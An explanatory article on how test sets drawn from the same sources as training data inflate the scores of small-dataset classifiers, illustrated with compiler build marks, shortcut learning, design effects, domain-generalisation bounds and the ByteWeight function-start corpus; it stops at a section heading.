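# Why test sets that resemble the training data overstate how well small-dataset classifiers generalise

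## What a test score measures and how a build marks a program

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, X-rays into fracture and no fracture, or positions in an executable file into function start and no function start. In machine learning, a training procedure replaces hand-written sorting rules. It takes examples labelled with the correct answer and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The developers then test the classifier on further labelled examples and publish the share it gets right.

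Readers usually take the share of test examples a classifier gets right as a forecast of its accuracy on new material, and the forecast is often too high. If the test examples come from the same programs, hospitals or speakers as the training examples, the score measures performance on those sources, and performance elsewhere can be much lower. The problem is worst with small datasets. Compiled programs are a good place to study it because a researcher can rebuild the same source code with a different compiler and change nothing else, whereas it is impossible to change only one thing about a patient.

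### Training, testing and the usual metrics

A classifier with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the classifier to the training set and use the validation set to make the choices that training leaves open, such as the type of model or how long to train it. A developer who tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly fitted the classifier to the validation set too, so developers don't use the test set until every choice is final.

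When examples are scarce, holding some back for testing leaves fewer to train on, and the score depends heavily on which ones are held back. Cross-validation eases both problems. The developer divides the data into equal parts, called folds (ten is a common number), trains the classifier on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. The average of these scores depends less on any one division of the data, but the folds still resemble one another because they all come from the same dataset.

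Suppose a test set holds 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 120 files, 90 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 96%, which sounds better than it is, because a program that never flags anything would reach 90%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and falls sharply if either is poor. In this example it is 82%.

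All of these depend on the threshold at which the classifier flags a file, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Precision also depends on how common malicious files are. If they made up 1% of the files instead of 10%, the classifier would have a precision of about 21% at the same error rates.

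A test score predicts a classifier's accuracy in use only if the test examples are drawn independently of one another and of the training data, from the same distribution that the classifier will face in use. The score alone doesn't show whether these conditions hold. If they do, the accuracy *a* on *n* test examples is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy in use, with a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), or about 0.6 percentage points for 96% on 1,000 files. If the test files come in families of near-copies, 1,000 of them carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent files, so this standard error is too small. If the files in use come from a different distribution, the estimate may be biased, and a larger test set of the same kind reduces the standard error but not the bias.

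### One function, several builds

Here is a complete function in the programming language C:

```c
int zero(void) { return 0; }
```

*A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (Ul Haq and Caballero, 2019) describes the standard way to turn such text into something a processor can run. A compiler translates the source files into object files, at a chosen optimisation level and for a particular processor and operating system. A linker then joins the object files into a binary, which is either an executable program or a library. Variable names and comments are lost in the process. `zero` becomes a few bytes that put the number 0 in `eax`, the register where a function on a 64-bit x86 processor leaves its result (Harvard CS 61 course notes).

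Which bytes depends on the build. With GCC, one of the two main open-source C compilers, a plain build gives these:

| Optimisation level | Machine instructions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| `-O0` (none) | `push rbp`; `mov rbp, rsp`; `mov eax, 0`; `pop rbp`; `ret` | 11 bytes |
| `-O1` | `mov eax, 0`; `ret` | 6 bytes |
| `-O2` | `xor eax, eax`; `ret` | 3 bytes |

*Why xor eax, eax?*, a post in Matt Godbolt's 2025 series on compiler optimisation, explains the last row. Combining a register with itself by exclusive-or always gives zero, and the instruction takes two bytes, while the plainer `mov` takes five. The extra instructions in the first row save and restore the frame pointer, a register that marks the function's place in memory. At `-O1` and above, GCC leaves the frame pointer out of functions that do not need it, according to *3.12 Options That Control Optimization* in its manual.

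All three versions do the same thing. But if someone built every malicious program in a collection at `-O2` and every harmless one at `-O1`, the bytes of `xor eax, eax` would help separate the two classes, and a classifier could score well without learning anything about malice. A feature that predicts the label within the collection but not in general is called a shortcut.

Compilers differ from one another as consistently as levels do. Kim, Genkin and Leach (2023), in *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries*, counted how often each binary used each register and each type of instruction, and fed the counts to a linear classifier, which essentially takes a weighted sum of them. On programs for 32-bit ARM processors, it distinguished between the compilers GCC and Clang with 99.2% accuracy. On 64-bit programs, it gave the most weight to a register that carries pointers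 between functions and another that always reads as zero, and the use of both reflects how the compiler generates code. Otsubo, Otsuka and Mimura (2022), in *Compiler Provenance Recovery for Multi-CPU Architectures Using a Centrifuge Mechanism*, trace the finding back to 2010, when Rosenblum, Miller and Zhu separated three compiler families with 92.4% accuracy.

Even the compiler's version matters, because a flag such as `-O2` names a bundle of techniques that changes between releases. According to the release notes, GCC 10 added the compiler's general inlining option to `-O2`, and GCC 12 added vectorisation, which handles several data items with one instruction. GCC 10 also cut the size limit for functions that the programmer has marked for inlining from 200 internal instructions to 70. In *Changes in inline behavior on O2 optimization level for GCC 10+*, a July 2025 post to the developers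 of the database PostgreSQL, Makhmutov counted 15 functions in their code that exceeded the old limit at `-O2` under GCC 9, and 174 that exceeded the new one under GCC 10. The classifier of Kim, Genkin and Leach distinguished GCC 6 from GCC 8 with 96.6% accuracy, and two versions of Clang with 85.2%.

Inlining changes which functions remain in a compiled program. The compiler copies the body of a small function into the place that calls it, then simplifies the copy. Godbolt (2025), in *Inlining*, gives the example of a routine that can switch letters to upper or lower case. When the compiler copies it into a caller that only converts to upper case, it removes the lower-case half. At `-O2`, a call to `zero` would leave only the constant 0, and the compiler would also remove any code that ran only for other values. The effect over a whole program is large. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025),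 in *What Makes the Best Decomposition?*, built 51 projects from the GNU free-software collection with many compilers and settings. With GCC, the average program had about 430 functions at `-O0`, 330 at `-O2` and 300 at `-O3`. With Clang, it had about 420 at both `-O0` and `-O1`, and 300 at the higher levels.

Builds also differ in the space between functions. At `-O2`, GCC starts functions at aligned addresses, typically multiples of 16 on x86, so the three bytes of `zero` may be followed by thirteen bytes of filler. At `-Os`, the setting for small files, GCC drops this alignment. Laight (2018), writing on the Linux kernel's mailing list, noted that GCC pads with a few very long `nop` instructions, which do nothing. A later kernel change, which Hiramatsu describes in a patch, replaced `nop` between functions with `int3`, an instruction that halts the program if anything jumps there by mistake.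 Microsoft's *Why would the incremental linker insert padding between section fragments?* gives another reason for gaps, which is that the linker leaves room after each function so that the next build can swap in a larger version. Filler doesn't affect what a program computes, but a classifier whose task is to find the starts of functions could do rather well by looking for it.

Finally, a build may use static linking, which copies library code into the executable instead of leaving it in a separate file to load at run time. A ten-line program may then contain hundreds of library functions, identical to those in every other program linked with the same library. This can make unrelated programs look alike and make the other marks of a build harder to detect. *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025), a study of programs for industrial controllers, reports about 92% accuracy at naming the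 compiler, with some confusion where shared library code resembled the output of other toolchains (the compiler, linker and libraries that together produce an executable).

Optimisation levels are harder to identify than compilers. Kim, Genkin and Leach reached 78.6% on five levels, 85.6% after merging `-O2` with `-O3`, and 99.3% when they only distinguished optimised from unoptimised binaries. Files that mix levels are harder still. *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) reports 93.0% on five levels for uniformly built libraries and 81.9% on a dataset where levels mix. Some of these figures are probably inflated, because Kim, Genkin and Leach used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on binaries that included many builds of the same projects. They also warn that software from an in-house toolchain may not show the same quirks.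 Still, it is hard to doubt that builds leave marks and that very simple methods can detect them.

Some properties of a function change little when the program is rebuilt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned*, found that simple counts, such as the number of calls into and out of a function, stay much the same across processors. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise both the program and the patterns its compiler produces. If only the program or only the compiler changes between training and testing, the two sets still share the other.

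### Three kinds of overlap

Scope is the range of programs, tasks or sources from which a dataset draws its examples. Scope overlap means that the same projects, or the same kind of software, appear in both training and test data. Projects with different names can also overlap, because they may share code. Jia and colleagues give the example of Bzip2 and Precomp, two compression programs that both contain the function `BZ2_bzCompress` and everything it calls. A developer who trains on Bzip2 and tests on Precomp is therefore testing partly on code that was in the training data.

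Compiler overlap means that the same compiler produced the training and test programs. A function-start detector trained and tested only on GCC's output never encounters the gaps that Microsoft's incremental linker leaves, so its score doesn't measure how well it handles them.

Build settings are all the choices made at compilation: compiler, version, optimisation level, flags, target processor and linked libraries. Two datasets can share a compiler and still differ in other settings. In Jia and colleagues' example, the compiler keeps four functions separate from `BZ2_bzCompress` when building Bzip2 at `-O1`, but folds them into it when building Precomp at `-O2`. If both programs had used `-O2`, this build-settings overlap would have made the two copies far more similar, and testing on one after training on the other far easier.

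### Ways to divide the data

A *source* is the unit that related examples come from, such as a software project, a person, an instrument or a published dataset. A *random split* ignores sources and assigns examples to the training and test sets at random. Suppose a dataset contains every function in ten different builds, and 80% of the examples go to training. For a given test example, the chance that none of the other nine builds of the same function is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

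A *grouped split* puts all functions from one project on the same side, so no test function has siblings in the training set. It does not remove overlap in compilers or build settings unless the developer groups by those as well, and it depends on an accurate list of sources, as Bzip2 and Precomp show. *Leave-one-source-out* is the most extreme form of grouping, in which the developer trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. With 51 projects this takes 51 training runs, and the spread of the 51 scores gives some idea of how much the score on a new project might differ.

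An *external test set* comes from an independent collection whose sources contributed nothing to training. An in-distribution test uses examples from the same sources and settings as the training data. The *optimism gap* is the score on an in-distribution test minus the score on new sources.

External sets of labelled binaries are hard to get. Maier, Weißberg and Rieck (2025) observe in *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis* that researchers who compile programs themselves can easily get labels such as function boundaries and optimisation levels from the compiler's debug information, but that these labels are usually missing for binaries found in the wild. Kim, Genkin and Leach ran their classifier on more than 42,000 binaries from three Linux distributions and could report its predictions but not how often they were right. Researchers therefore test on binaries they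 can build, which tend to resemble the ones they trained on.

### What "small" means

A dataset can be small because it has few examples, or because its many examples come from few independent sources. In the first case, with 200 test files and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points even if every assumption holds. As an example of the second, BinKit, the benchmark that Kim, Kim and colleagues released, contains 36,256,322 functions in 243,128 binaries, built from only 51 GNU packages with 1,352 combinations of compiler, options and processor. It is a rich collection for studying compilers, but for estimating how a classifier will do on unfamiliar software, its effective sample size is closer to 51, and all 51 packages belong to one family of projects.

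Sources can also be very unequal. Kim, Genkin and Leach re-examined a published set of 15,925 binaries for 64-bit ARM that an earlier neural network had used in chunks of 2,048 bytes, so that large files supplied more examples. The 50 largest files came to 2.1 GB and the other 15,875 to 1.9 GB. When Kim, Genkin and Leach removed duplicates and every file over 1 MB, the network's accuracy on optimisation level fell from 91.7% to 72.9%. They put this down to overfitting on the large files. Yet retraining on the smaller files brought the figure back only to 75.2%, which suggests that much of the original score had simply been a score on a few large and easy programs. (Accuracy on the compiler family fell to 2.1%, far below the 50% of a coin toss, and a result that bad probably has some further cause.)

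## Why shared sources raise the score, and why few sources make it worse

### The score as a weighted average

Call a test example familiar if the training set contains a near-copy of it or other examples from the same source, and new if it does not. Let *q* be the share of the test set that is familiar, *f* the classifier's accuracy on that share, and *g* its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

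*a* = *qf* + (1 − *q*)*g*

If 80% of the test set is familiar, and the classifier gets 99% of that part right but only 70% of the new part, its score is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% = 93.2%. Someone who runs it only on unfamiliar programs gets 70%, so the optimism gap is 23.2 points. In general, the gap is *q*(*f* − *g*), where *q* is the familiar share of the test set, and *f* and *g* are the classifier's accuracy on the familiar and new parts. Overlap therefore doesn't bias the estimate if the classifier is equally accurate on both parts. It biases the estimate most with flexible classifiers, which can memorise more.

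It is better to test on new examples than to work backwards from the score using *g* = (*a* − *qf*)/(1 − *q*), because *q* is hard to estimate and the division magnifies errors. Counting duplicates gives only a lower limit on *q*, since two functions can be related without being copies. At *q* = 0.8, an error of one point in *a* moves *g* by five points, and at *q* = 0.95 it moves *g* by twenty.

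A random split of a dataset with many examples per source pushes *q* close to 1. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on smartphone motion-sensor recordings. Thirty people carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs, which gave 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. A random forest (many decision trees that vote) classified each record by activity. With a random split, its error was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. When Saeb and colleagues kept all of each person's records on the same side of a two-way split, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with thirty.

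Everyone in this dataset did all six activities, so recognising the person would not reveal the activity. The random split raised the score because the classifier had already seen how this person walks. The 27% figure is a little pessimistic, since splitting two people two ways leaves only one to train on, whereas a finished classifier would train on both. But most of the difference in scores is real, and the random split did not show it.

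### How a shortcut wins

A shortcut can raise the score even if no test example is related to a training example, as long as both sets share whatever produced the shortcut, such as a compiler. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut as a part of the input that, given the rest of the input, adds information about the label during training but not when the classifier is in use.

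Suppose that in a collection of malicious and harmless programs, a mark left by the build process predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Elsewhere it is correct 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A feature of the malicious code itself predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere. A classifier trained on the collection that can use only one of the two will use the mark, and will score 95% within the collection and 50% outside it.

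One might hope that a classifier with access to both would balance them. The best way to combine independent features, if the two classes are equally common, is to give each a vote of weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often it is right. The mark gets a weight of 2.94 and the true feature 1.10, so whenever they disagree the mark wins, and the true feature might as well not be there. It takes three independent true features, all voting against the mark, to overrule it:

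| What the classifier uses | Accuracy in the collection | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 75% | 75% |
| The mark, with or without one true feature | 95% | 50% |
| Three true features | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Three true features and the mark | 95.6% | 70.3% |

Training to minimise error in the collection produces the result in the last row. Removing the mark would lower the score by 11 points on an in-distribution test and raise it by 14 points everywhere else, but a developer who has only the in-distribution test would see only the drop.

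In this calculation, the network relies on the mark because it is the more predictive feature, but real networks can do worse. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which networks relied on the less predictive of two features, apparently because it was easier to extract. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes experiments on pictures of birds in which a watery background predicted the type of bird 95% of the time. The network learned this shortcut more easily when the correlation was stronger.

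A classifier can learn to rely on a shortcut even when it is rare. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), experimenters trained a text classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative, and planted actors' names that each went with one class. When such a name appeared in 1% of the training data, the classifier relied on it almost completely and misclassified every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite class. Even names in 0.1% of the data had a marked effect. A shortcut this rare barely changes an in-distribution score, because it affects so few of the test examples.

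### Six sources and forty attributes

So far we have assumed that the shortcut exists. When a dataset has few sources, shortcuts also arise by chance, and the probability of this is easy to calculate.

If a dataset contains six software projects, each entirely malicious or entirely harmless, a build attribute that has nothing to do with malice can still predict the label perfectly by chance. One such yes/no attribute is whether the compiler keeps the frame pointer. If each project independently has it or lacks it with equal probability, the attribute matches the label in all six projects with probability 1/64. An attribute that is the opposite of the label in all six is just as useful to a classifier, so the chance of a perfect shortcut is 1/32.

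That chance is small for one attribute, but a build has many. With 40 independent attributes, the chance that at least one is a perfect shortcut is 1 − (31/32)⁴⁰, or about 72%. With ten projects instead of six, it is about 7.5%, and with twenty it is below 1 in 10,000. Imperfect shortcuts are even more common. At least one of the 40 attributes will almost certainly fit five or more of the six projects, whereas with twenty projects the chance that one fits at least nineteen is about 0.16%.

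The number of functions does not affect this calculation. Even if each project supplied 100,000 functions instead of 100, all the functions in a project would share the same build attribute and label, so there would still be only six coin tosses. Adding more functions from the same six projects makes the classifier more confident in predictions based on the coincidence.

Unlike coin flips, real attributes are often not independent. One compiler version fixes dozens of them at once, so 40 attributes may amount to only a handful of independent ones, which lowers the odds that one will match the label by chance. But people often collect the two classes from different places. If the malicious programs all come from one archive and the harmless ones from a fresh installation of an operating system, build marks will follow the label because the sources differ.

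When all of a source's records have the same label, a random split can give a perfect score to a classifier that does no better than chance on new sources. Saeb and colleagues give an example with ten records from each of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Under a random split, the training set nearly always contains other records of the person being tested, so the classifier can learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it scores 100%. When tested on people who are not in the training set, it classifies the slower healthy person as ill and the faster patient as healthy, and scores about 50%.

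*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* describes this as confounding between identity and diagnosis, and argues that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. Splitting by person gives a less inflated score, but the final classifier, trained on all four people, still depends on who they are.

When there are very few sources, leave-one-source-out can also miss an attribute that follows the label only by chance. If the attribute follows the label in all six projects, it predicts the left-out project correctly in every round. Leave-one-source-out is still fair on average, because an attribute that fits five projects by luck fits the sixth only half the time. But that average is over all the sets of six projects the developer might have collected, and the developer has only one set to test on.

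Saeb and colleagues also simulated the effect of adding people. They generated records for between 4 and 32 subjects, half of them ill, and varied how much people differed from one another for reasons unrelated to the disease. They then compared the error estimated under each kind of split with the true error on ten further subjects. The random split always underestimated the error, most of all with the fewest subjects. With only four, increasing the differences between people hardly changed the error under a random split but sharply raised it under a split by person. As subjects were added, individuals became harder to recognise from their features and the two estimates moved closer together, though the random split was still too optimistic at 32.

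### What 2,000 functions from ten projects are worth

The effects above bias the score upward. Having few sources also makes the score more variable, even when the training and test sets have no sources in common.

Suppose a test set has *k* projects with *m* functions each, or *n* = *km* in all. Write 1 for each function the classifier gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong. At an accuracy of *a*, each of these numbers has variance *a*(1 − *a*). Let two numbers from the same project have correlation ρ, and two from different projects none. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances, and each function has *m* − 1 companions in its own project, which gives *n*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρ*a*(1 − *a*). Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the measured accuracy:

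*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual variance for independent examples. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics, where interviewers often question many people in the same neighbourhood. Dividing *n* by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision.

With 2,000 functions from ten projects and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the effective sample size is about 96. If the measured accuracy is 90%, the 95% margin of error is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 from the formula for independent examples.

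Even a correlation of 0.1 makes accuracy vary widely between projects. It means that 10% of the total variance lies between projects. At 90% overall accuracy, that gives the accuracy on individual projects a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so it would not be unusual for the classifier to get nearly everything right in one project and 80% in another. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses almost the same values to simulate a good text classifier applied to the writing of different people.

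Labelling more functions per project soon adds little. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *k*/ρ, which is 100 for these ten projects. Twenty functions from each would already give an effective sample size of 69, and the other 1,800 raise it only to 96. Taking 2,000 functions from a hundred projects, twenty from each, would give 690.

The margin of 6.0 points is still too narrow, because ten projects are too few to estimate the variation between them well. Anglin corrects for this by taking the multiplier from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sources minus one. For ten projects, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin to 6.9 points. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone, and 94.7% of the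 time when the *t* multiplier was also used.

The effective sample size also depends on what is being measured. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a dataset of 1,000 rows that was equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. A classifier might well have similar precision on every project but widely varying recall, in which case the two need different margins of error.

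Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, show that a large design effect does not mean a random split will be optimistic. They trained models on three American health surveys and compared random folds with folds that kept each geographic cluster whole. Random folds produced no appreciable optimism in any of the three. In the survey of high-school students, the predicted outcome had a design effect of 18.4, yet the choice of folds changed the AUC by no more than 0.0005.

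In the simulations, optimism rose with the correlation within clusters of the model's own predictions. At a correlation of 0.10, the random split was unbiased for practical purposes. It overstated the AUC by 0.011 at a correlation of 0.39 and by 0.024 at 0.62. In the real surveys, the correlation was between 0.02 and 0.04.

Karim and Hossain also found no optimism when clusters differed in their outcomes but the model's inputs did not reveal the cluster. They found almost none when the inputs differed between clusters but the clusters had no effect of their own on the outcome. A random split overstates performance when both conditions hold: the classifier can recognise the source, and the source helps predict the label. Compiled programs easily meet the first condition, and they meet the second whenever the labels are unevenly spread across projects.

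Small datasets with flexible classifiers are much closer to the phone data, where Saeb and colleagues found a bias of 25 points with two people, than to the main simulation, where the biases were one or two hundredths. The simulation used 60 clusters and a logistic regression on eight inputs, which has little room to memorise anything, whereas the phone data had 561 features and as few as two people. Of the three types of model that Karim and Hossain tried, the random forest was the most affected.

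### Choosing the best of several models

If a developer compares several models on one test set and publishes the best score, both problems get worse.

Choosing the model with the highest test score turns variance in the scores into an upward bias. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their measured scores differ only by independent chance errors. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With a test set of 2,000 independent functions, the standard error is 0.67 points, and the top model will appear to have an accuracy of about 91%. If the 2,000 functions come from ten projects, the standard error is 3.07 points, and the top model will appear to have an accuracy of nearly 95%. Models usually fail on many of the same functions, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls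 from 4.7 points to 3.3, which is still larger than many of the improvements for which people publish new models.

Comparing models on such a test set also favours those that benefit most from the overlap. The classifier from the beginning scores 99% on familiar examples and 70% on new ones, which gives 93.2% overall. A classifier that memorises less might score 95% on familiar examples and 80% on new ones. Its overall score on the same test set would be lower, at 92.0%, although it is ten points better on new examples. A larger test set of the same kind would make developers more likely to choose the wrong model.

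To avoid both effects, the training, validation and test sets must each come from different sources. This is hard with only ten projects, because any project used for validation or testing can't be used for training. Nested cross-validation can reduce this loss. Each round of leave-one-source-out holds out one source for testing, and the developer makes the choice using only the others.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

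How far can the accuracy fall on new material? The best-known general answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain, in their sense, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the correct labels. For every classifier *h* in some family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

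error of *h* in the new domain ≤ error of *h* in the training domain + ½*D* + *S* + λ

The first term on the right is the error on fresh examples from the training domain, which a random split estimates. The other three terms limit how much higher the error can be on a different domain.

*D* is the distance between the two sets of inputs, as far as this family of classifiers can detect it. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½*D*. Estimating *D* requires no labels, and a developer can approximate distances of this kind by training another classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

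*S* accounts for the error in estimating the distance from finite samples. With *m*′ unlabelled examples from each domain, it equals 4√((2*v* log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ))/*m*′), where *v*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

λ is the sum of the errors, in the two domains, of the single classifier that does best on both together. If it is large, no classifier in the family suits both domains, and training on one cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the other.

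The proof compares *h* with that best joint classifier, *h*\*. In the new domain, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *D*, they disagree at most ½*D* more often in the new domain than in the training domain. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound, apart from *S*.

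In the earlier build mark example, suppose the family contains only the mark and the single true feature. The mark's error is 5% in the collection. The two classifiers disagree on 27.5% of examples there and on 50% elsewhere, so ½*D* is 22.5 points. The true feature has the lower combined error over both domains, with 25% in each, so λ is 50%. The bound is therefore 77.5%, while the mark's actual error elsewhere is 50%. The theorem holds, but its bound is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

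*S* is a worse problem because it can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. For linear classifiers on 100 features, *v* is 101, and with 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, *S* is about 1.8. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 23 million examples from each domain. λ usually cannot be measured without some labelled examples from the new domain, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, and the developer lacks these. The bound is therefore of little use for forecasting a score, but it shows what a random split leaves out. The split estimates only the first term, which a developer can reduce to zero without changing *D* or λ.

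Ben-David and colleagues' theorem concerns one training domain and one new one. More recent work asks how many domains a developer needs. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, suppose that the training domains are a random sample from some population, as if one drew software projects out of a hat, and that at least one classifier in the family has an acceptable error on all of them. They then bound the share of new domains on which the trained classifier exceeds a chosen error. With *n* training domains, the bound is proportional to

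(*d* log² *n* + log(1/δ))/*n*

where *d* measures how freely the family can succeed on some domains while failing on others. They also prove that, for a slightly enlarged set of domains, no method can do better than about (*d* + log(1/δ))/*n*. The number of examples per domain matters only until the error on each training domain is known accurately enough. After that, only more domains help, which is the coin-toss argument again in a far more general form.

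The guarantee does not cover ordinary training, which minimises the average error. Dwork and colleagues' method minimises the error on the worst training domain, and they explain why with an example of two classifiers. One has an error of 30% on every domain. The other has an error of 0% on half the domains and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is only 25%, but that classifier is useless on half of new domains.

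*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the average error instead, and again finds separate terms for the number of domains and the number of examples in each. Because of the extra terms, the risk of overfitting is higher when a model must work on new domains, so the best model for new domains should be simpler than the best one for familiar domains. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the model that memorised less was the better one to deploy.

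For small samples, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a bound for models trained with a penalty on complexity. The part of the bound that depends on sample size rests on a doubtful step in the proof. The other part is sound. It is proportional to the average distance between the training domains and the new ones, so collecting more data from the training domains doesn't reduce it. A companion paper, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), argues that the number of examples needed per domain falls as domains are added, but only down to a floor. That floor applies to what the proof can guarantee, and actual classifiers may need fewer examples. Still, it is a reasonable warning against the opposite extreme of taking one function from each of a thousand projects.

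### When a random split is right

A random split gives the correct score, however much the test set overlaps with the training data, if the test set and the inputs from the classifier's users have the same familiar share. In the formula at the start, *q* is that share for the test set. If *u* is the share for users' inputs, the test overstates the classifier's accuracy for those users by (*q* − *u*)(*f* − *g*). For example, the classifier that scored 93.2% will be right 84.5% of the time if half of what users submit is familiar.

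Ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if new cases are related to the training data in the same way as held-out cases are. Correlation within the dataset does not matter as long as the new cases share it. Because the folds are random, every held-out example has the same statistical relationship to the examples used for training. If a future example has that relationship too, its expected error must be the same. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) derives this criterion for squared error, and *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extends it to any measure of error.

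Where the condition fails, Yuval and Rosset propose keeping the random folds and adding a correction for the difference. The correction requires a statistical model of how the examples are related. For binaries, a developer would need to know how strongly functions from the same project resemble each other and whether the next project will be different.

The choice of split therefore depends on what the classifier is for. Anglin says that, for texts, a split by person is unnecessary if the classifier will never be applied to anyone outside the dataset, since the habits of those people are then worth learning. A company that wants to label functions only in its own fifty products is in the same position. Saeb and colleagues add that a model meant to follow known patients over time should be tested on later records of the same patients. For the company, that means training on older builds and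 testing on newer ones, because a random split could put builds made with a later compiler in the training set.

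## A case history: finding where functions begin in compiled programs

Companies usually strip a program before releasing it, which means removing the table of each function's name, position and length. An analyst studying a stripped program, perhaps because it is malware, has to work out where its functions begin. Decompilers, which translate machine code back into something like C, need this information, as do 30 of the 61 methods for comparing binaries that Ul Haq and Caballero surveyed.

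The task is to decide, for every byte of code, whether a function starts there. In unoptimised builds the answer is often obvious. At `-O0`, the function `zero`, introduced earlier, starts with `push rbp; mov rbp, rsp`, as does nearly every other function. At `-O2`, it starts with `xor eax, eax`, which is also common in the middle of functions.

By 2015, two learned detectors had identified function starts with F1 scores above 98%, and the task looked nearly solved. Later tests on other programs gave much lower scores, and researchers took about ten years to work out why.

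### ByteWeight and its corpus

The older tools rely on hand-written rules. IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler, and Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency, follow calls from one function to the next and look for known patterns at the start of functions. These patterns need updating whenever compilers change. *Learning to Analyze Binary Computer Code* (Rosenblum, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) instead treated the task as classification, so that a program could learn the patterns from labelled examples.

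*BYTEWEIGHT* (Bao, Burket and colleagues, 2014) made this approach popular. Its detector, ByteWeight, builds a tree of instruction sequences. Each path from the root is one sequence, and the number at its end is the share of that sequence's occurrences in the training data that began a function. To judge a new position, ByteWeight follows the path that matches the instructions there and reads the number at its end. Before building the tree, it replaces constants and the targets of calls and jumps with placeholders, so functions that differ only in an address look the same. A function with these replacements is called a normalised function.

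Bao and colleagues tested ByteWeight on 2,200 binaries built with three compilers at four optimisation levels for two operating systems. It missed 44,621 functions and reported 43,992 false ones, while IDA missed 266,672 and reported 459,247 false ones. On 64-bit Linux files, ByteWeight's F1 score was 98.8%.

A year later, Shin, Song and Moazzezi (2015), in *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, applied a recurrent network to the same corpus. Such a network reads its input one byte at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Theirs reads the code in both directions, so its classification of a byte can depend on the bytes before and after it, whereas ByteWeight uses only what follows. The network scored 98.3% on Linux files, and most later detectors were tested on the same corpus.

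The corpus contains 2,200 binaries but far fewer programs. Its Linux part consists of 129 programs, each built with two compilers at four levels for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, which makes 2,064 files. Its Windows part consists of 17 programs, each built at four levels for the same two kinds of processor, which makes another 136. If each software project counts as one source, the Linux part has only three sources, all of them GNU packages. Of its programs, 104 come from coreutils, which contains basic commands such as `ls` and `cp`, 16 from binutils and nine from findutils.

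### One library in a hundred programs

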